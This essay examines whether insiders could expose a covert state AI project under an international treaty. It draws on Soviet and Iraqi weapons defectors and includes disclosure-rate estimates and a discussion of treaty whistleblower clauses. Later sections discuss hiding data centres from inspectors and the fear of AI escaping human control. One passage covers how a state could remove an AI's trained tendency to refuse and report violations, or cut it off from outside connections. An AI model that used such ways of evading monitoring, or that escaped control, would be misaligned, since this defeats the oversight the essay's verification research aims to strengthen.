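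Member states would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, threats, prosecution, imprisonment and violence. Secrecy contracts would be void where they restricted protected reports, and mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement. Member states would offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, issue safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their journeys.

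The draft does not mention Alibek, but the asylum clause fits his situation closely. He did not expect permission to leave Russia with his family, and he would not stay in New York without them. Safe-conduct documents would have helped only if Russian border guards honoured them. The secrecy clause corresponds to the agreements that Soviet scientists signed at each stage of their careers. The ban on retaliation addresses threats like that of a manager who proposed killing Pasechnik after he defected.

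Scher and colleagues explain that existing arms control gives informants little protection. IAEA rules encourage internal reporting, but neither they nor the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from retaliation by their own governments. The 1951 Refugee Convention could provide a basis for asylum, since it protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but it might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to make clear that AI whistleblowers qualify.

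They also cite two American immigration laws. The CIA Act of 1949 allowed up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, to settle in the United States if this served national security or intelligence work. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992, passed the year Alibek arrived, provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with expertise in fields including biological weapons. These laws are good precedents for taking people in but weaker ones for the rest of Article X, because the United States passed them alone and needed no promise from Moscow to let anyone leave.

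The draft's confidentiality rules also conflict. Its technical body must keep whistleblowers' identities secret except when disclosure is strictly necessary, but another paragraph requires the same body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Article X does not say which rule would take priority, so a Chinese or American employee who reported their own government through this channel could reasonably worry that the report would reach that government.

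Challenge inspections would follow up credible tips. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could watch the site during that time and search people and vehicles as they left. That is much less time than the months of negotiation before the 1991 visits, and less even than the weekend Alibek used to disinfect Obolensk. But an inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as their model, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The host would also have a say in choosing the inspectors, and no member would receive more than 20 inspections a year.

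Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online draft from If Anyone Builds It with the same aim, describes itself as illustrative and states that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The unresolved points in Article X are therefore probably best read as matters for negotiators to settle.

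### Finding work that nobody has declared

Scher returned to the subject in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among eight measures aimed at covert projects, based on an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks. Scher recommends secure channels with an anonymous option, strong incentives if possible, and asylum guarantees that extend to a whistleblower's family.

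As a model for rewards, it cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. That model may be difficult to copy in a treaty, because exposing a secret state project might produce no fine to share. Scher and colleagues had already noted that governments might see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

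Scher argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Data centres and chips are the only inputs that leave much physical trace, and some research needs relatively few chips. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known language models took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. By contrast, satellites could photograph the bunkers at Stepnogorsk, although analysts couldn't tell what was in the fermenters.

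Larger projects are easier to find, but some could still be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts 20.2 million AI chips produced, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. It expects that all but roughly a million could be traced, which limits how large a hidden data centre could be. The paper suggests whistleblower programmes to help find a data centre that a state is deliberately concealing.

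In his catalogue, Scher also suggests that national leaders publicly declare secret AI research a serious offence, even when a superior orders it, and encourage people to report it. The KGB instead gave Soviet scientists briefings that justified their work, though Scher does not make this comparison. A leader planning to cheat could make the declaration and still arrange similar briefings in private, but staff would at least know that the work was forbidden.

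### Channels that exist now

Current laws mostly deal with employees who report a company to their own government. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some statutes only let whistleblowers bring a claim if their employer retaliates, while others also pay rewards.

Scher and colleagues point out that Recital 172 of the EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. But the act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would probably not help someone working on a secret state project.

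California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects only those employees of frontier AI developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. The act does not list outside evaluators, the private organisations that test AI models, as recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

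Federal protection for AI whistleblowers seems to depend mainly on older laws not written for AI, such as the one behind the SEC's whistleblower programme. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress pass whistleblower protections as part of a package on automated AI research.

Reporting one's government to a rival is much more dangerous than reporting a company to one's own government. The employee may be committing espionage or treason, and ordinary whistleblower law offers no defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes an intermediate option for a government-led AI project, giving staff whistleblower protections and formal ways to dissent. Such channels could correct mistakes or expose officials who were hiding something from their leaders. They would be less useful if the leaders had approved the violation. Alibek worked within the system when he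 drafted the decree ending Biopreparat's offensive role, and the decree came back with an order to keep the factories ready for production.

Article X would protect whistleblowers who report to a rival government, but a state that was already breaking the treaty might also break its promise to protect them. Asylum depends less on that state's good faith because another government can offer it on its own, as the United States did during the Cold War. The whistleblower still has to get out of the country, though.

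## Whether insiders would expose a covert AI project

Protection and asylum help only if someone who knows about a violation decides to report it in time. Biopreparat ran for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. A covert AI project would probably employ far fewer people and finish much sooner, so the Soviet case may be less informative about the chance of catching one than it first appears.

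### A rate from one defection

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Biopreparat employed roughly 35,000 people, the middle of the usual range, and had one senior disclosure in 15 years, or one per 525,000 person-years. A three-year AI project with 300 staff would involve 900 person-years. At the Soviet rate, the chance of at least one disclosure would be 1 − e^(−900/525,000), or about 0.2 per cent.

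Most of those 35,000 people had little to disclose, though. Nobody has counted how many knew enough to tell a foreign government something important. If only 1,000 did, the rate was one disclosure per 15,000 person-years, and the AI project's chance of exposure rises to about 6 per cent, provided that all 300 of its staff know what they are working on. A 50 per cent chance would require one disclosure per 1,300 person-years, more than ten times this higher Soviet rate.

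*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar model to test conspiracy claims, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes estimated leak rates from three real secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The lowest rate was about 4 leaks per million people per year, and the highest was about 60 times that. At those rates, the imaginary AI project, with its 900 person-years, would have between a 0.4 per cent and a nearly 20 per cent chance of being exposed.

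Grimes chose his numbers to favour the people keeping the secret. With PRISM, for example, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, although far fewer would have known about it. But he could only use secrets that had come out, which may make leaks look more common than they are. The Soviet calculation has the same bias.

Iraq's biological weapons programme, which Smithson estimates had about 500 workers, was closer in size to an AI project. It restarted in 1983, and its former head, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, defected in August 1995. At a rate of one senior disclosure in at most 6,000 person-years, the AI project would have about a 14 per cent chance of exposure. But UN inspectors had been investigating Iraq for four years by the time Kamel defected, and he was not a typical employee.

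All these figures are very uncertain because a single event is weak evidence about a rate. If Pasechnik had not defected, the wait for a senior defector might have been 18 years, or much longer. Even if defections were purely random, the 95 per cent confidence interval from one defection after 15 years would run from a fortieth of the estimated rate to nearly four times it. The 6 per cent figure could therefore be anything from under 0.2 per cent to about 20 per cent.

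Defections can depend on shared conditions and on one another. Grimes assumes that leaks are independent, and in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* he calls the process "memoryless". But Soviet scientists heard the same KGB briefings and faced the same penalties. After fifteen years without a senior defector, three insiders came forward between 1989 and 1992, as the Soviet system was collapsing. Pasechnik's defection also contributed to Alibek's, because it led to the exchange of visits on which Alibek saw that the Americans had no programme.

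This makes a large staff less of a safeguard than the calculation implies. If nine in ten violators could keep their entire staff loyal, the chance of exposure could never rise much above one in ten, however many people they employed.

The philosopher Charles Pigden, quoted in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little and gain a lot by leaving. Biopreparat's members faced nearly the opposite situation. Insiders should come forward at a higher rate under an AI agreement with safe reporting channels and asylum than they did in the Soviet program, but nobody knows whether the rate would be ten times higher.

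### How many people would know

Two groups of researchers have counted the contributors that AI developers list in technical papers and announcements for models from 2023 to 2025.

| Model | Developer | Listed contributors | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 287 | Baker and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 | Scher and colleagues |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 1,254 | Baker and colleagues |
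| Llama 3 | Meta | 529 or 559 | both |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 | Scher and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 | Scher and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 | Scher and colleagues |

The companies define contributors differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that 300 is a reasonable project size and that a capable team can be smaller. Scher and colleagues put the combined technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. They also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget.

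These lists leave out many possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues point out that a hidden data centre also needs builders, maintenance workers, security guards, and suppliers of chips and electricity. Finance, procurement and legal staff would handle the paperwork. An unusual hiding place might involve more people. For example, a state could build a data centre under water to hide it from satellites, but few companies have experience of doing this.

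Tampering with chips to defeat monitoring would involve other people as well. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals. The work might also require specialists in hardware security. One academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, so inspectors could try to give most of them a chance to talk.

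None of the people who built or supplied the Soviet factories is known to have exposed the programme. Most would have seen only a factory that made ordinary products. An AI agreement could make violations easier for such people to recognise by requiring every large group of chips to be on a register. An electrician working in an unregistered data centre could then report it without knowing what the chips were doing. The electrician would need some way to check the register, though, and a state could still disguise the building as a military computing centre.

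A secret project inside a registered data centre would be harder for support staff to notice. The engineers training the model would be most likely to recognise a violation, but even they might not if the rule limited total computing power, because someone working on one part of a training run could honestly believe the whole run was within the limit. The violator could also pass off banned work as part of a permitted project. This would be a form of compartmentalisation, though probably less thorough than at Vector.

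### Reasons to talk and chances to leave

Scher and colleagues expect that some people in a secret AI project would be afraid of what they were building. A Soviet scientist could believe that a weapon would stay in its bunker unless there was a war. Someone who thinks a superintelligent AI could escape human control would not have that reassurance, and by reporting the project they would also be protecting their own family.

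That argument is plausible, but a government would choose whom to recruit. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law. Those who carried on in secret would probably be less worried about the technology or more loyal to their government than the average researcher today. Their managers could also tell them, as the KGB told Soviet scientists, that the other side was cheating.

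Most AI researchers can travel far more freely than Biopreparat's staff could. They attend international conferences and change jobs, and many have lived abroad. A government running a covert project could take away their passports or move them to a closed site, but colleagues elsewhere might notice if several well-known researchers stopped publishing and travelling. For this reason, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets inspectors monitor where people with experience of restricted research work.

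Travel restrictions may also fail to stop senior people, who tend to know the most and have the most freedom to leave. Pasechnik had permission to go to Paris, and Kamel was probably the second most powerful man in Iraq when he left for Jordan. A small AI project might have only a handful of senior people.

### What outsiders could detect

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes AI development as harder to detect than missile silos, which satellites can count, but easier to detect than biological weapons laboratories, which look like ordinary ones. He calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event", since it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. But the same chips can also do permitted research or run commercial products, so inspectors cannot tell how they are being used just by seeing the building.

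The chance of detecting a covert project therefore depends heavily on its size. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

Much of the research could fit within that last group. Scher considers clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Clusters of that size would have been enough for many past innovations. An AI team could make part of its progress in an ordinary office, whereas Biopreparat needed fermenters, test chambers and an island to turn its research into weapons.

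Scher, however, cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small tests but fail in large models, and research showing that some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A covert team would eventually want a large cluster to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. If it used a cluster that was already monitored, inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code. Nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of computing power holds back research, so it is hard to say how long a team could manage without a large cluster.

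### When AI does the research

The headcounts above assume that people do most of the work. AI companies are trying to automate their own research and engineering, and AI already does a growing share of it. In 2026, Scher judged that people were still important but expected the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. He thinks AI might do a large share of the research, or even all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force.

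Automating AI research would weaken the case for relying on insiders more than any other difference from Biopreparat. At present a covert project needs both experts and chips, and either could expose it. Scher argues that once AI can do the research, the project will need only the chips. If automation reduced the hypothetical project from 300 people to 30, the chance of exposure in the more favourable Soviet calculation would fall from 6 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. A state could run as many copies of its AI researchers as its chips allowed, and the copies would not meet outsiders at conferences or defect.

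Baker and colleagues expect that humans might still lead the organisation, build and maintain the data centres, and oversee how the AI is used. The witnesses would then mostly be senior officials, who have the most to lose, and support staff, who may know the least about the research.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could require developers to train every AI system that does engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could skip or remove this training, but the people who did so would know and could report it themselves.

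The idea is worth testing, but it would probably work better against a company breaking the rules than against a government. A few trusted engineers might be enough to remove the training. A state could also run the AI on computers with no outside connection, so that a report would reach only the people running the project. And the AI would have to recognise a violation from the tasks it was given, a problem compartmentalisation also creates for human staff.

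### Whether an agreement could wait

Even a reliable insider may come forward too late. Daley argues that discovering a banned training run after the model has been finished and copied "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors can dismantle a fermenter fifteen years after it was installed, but they cannot be sure of finding every copy of a model.

A violation could happen quickly. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach that limit, and they are unsure whether inspectors could find a data centre with 1,600, which would take about a week at the same efficiency. Crossing the limit wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous model, but the training run might be over before anyone had arranged to meet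 an inspector.

The preparations would take longer. The state would have to obtain chips, build or convert a site and recruit staff, and each step would create witnesses before training began. An early report from a supplier might therefore be more useful than a complete account from a senior scientist three years later. Inspectors would also have to act on it quickly. After Pasechnik defected, it took fifteen months to get Western experts into four institutes.

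### False reports

Quick action on a single source can also go badly wrong. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball" sought asylum in Germany and said he had worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence passed his reports to Washington but gave American officials almost no direct access to him. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used the claims at the UN Security Council in February 2003 to argue that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories. In 2011 the engineer admitted he had made up the story and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

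Kamel's disclosures in 1995 were much more useful, partly because inspectors could compare them with evidence they already had. Smithson says some UN inspectors suspected from their first biological inspection that Iraq was lying. Iraq had bought about 40 tons of nutrients for growing bacteria, supposedly for its health ministry, and could not explain where much of the supply had gone. In July, a month before Kamel defected, it admitted producing biological agents. After he defected, Iraqi officials admitted putting the agents into weapons and handed over a large collection of documents, which they blamed him for hiding.

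Kamel told the inspectors that he had also ordered the weapons destroyed. Smithson supports this claim, writing that Kamel gave the order in May 1991 and that his subordinates treated the agents with chemicals and blew up the munitions. American officials who later cited his defection as evidence of Iraqi deception rarely mentioned that part, which shows that even an honest insider's testimony can mislead when it is quoted selectively.

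When Curveball told his story, no UN inspectors were in Iraq to check it, because they had left in December 1998. They returned in November 2002 and had found no mobile laboratories when the invasion began the following March. An inspection can expose a false report, but only if governments are willing to wait for the result and believe it.

False reports could also be a problem for an AI agreement. An informant might invent a secret project to get asylum or a reward, or a rival government might plant a story to get inspectors into a sensitive laboratory. Baker and colleagues would therefore pay rewards only when other evidence confirms a report. This reduces the incentive to lie for money, but it does less to deter people from lying to get asylum. A person in danger may need to leave before anyone can check their story, so the decision to protect them probably has to be separate from the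 decision to believe them.

According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a tip from a national intelligence agency may be ambiguous or even fake, so some nuclear agreements let inspectors follow it up at almost any location. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and test the cloth for particles of nuclear material. An AI project leaves nothing quite like those particles, and a state could erase the files within the 24 hours' notice that Article X gives. But researchers usually keep notes, code and records of their experiments, and Scher proposes international warrants to search for them. An insider who could tell inspectors which computers to examine and what the files should contain would make such a search much more likely to succeed.
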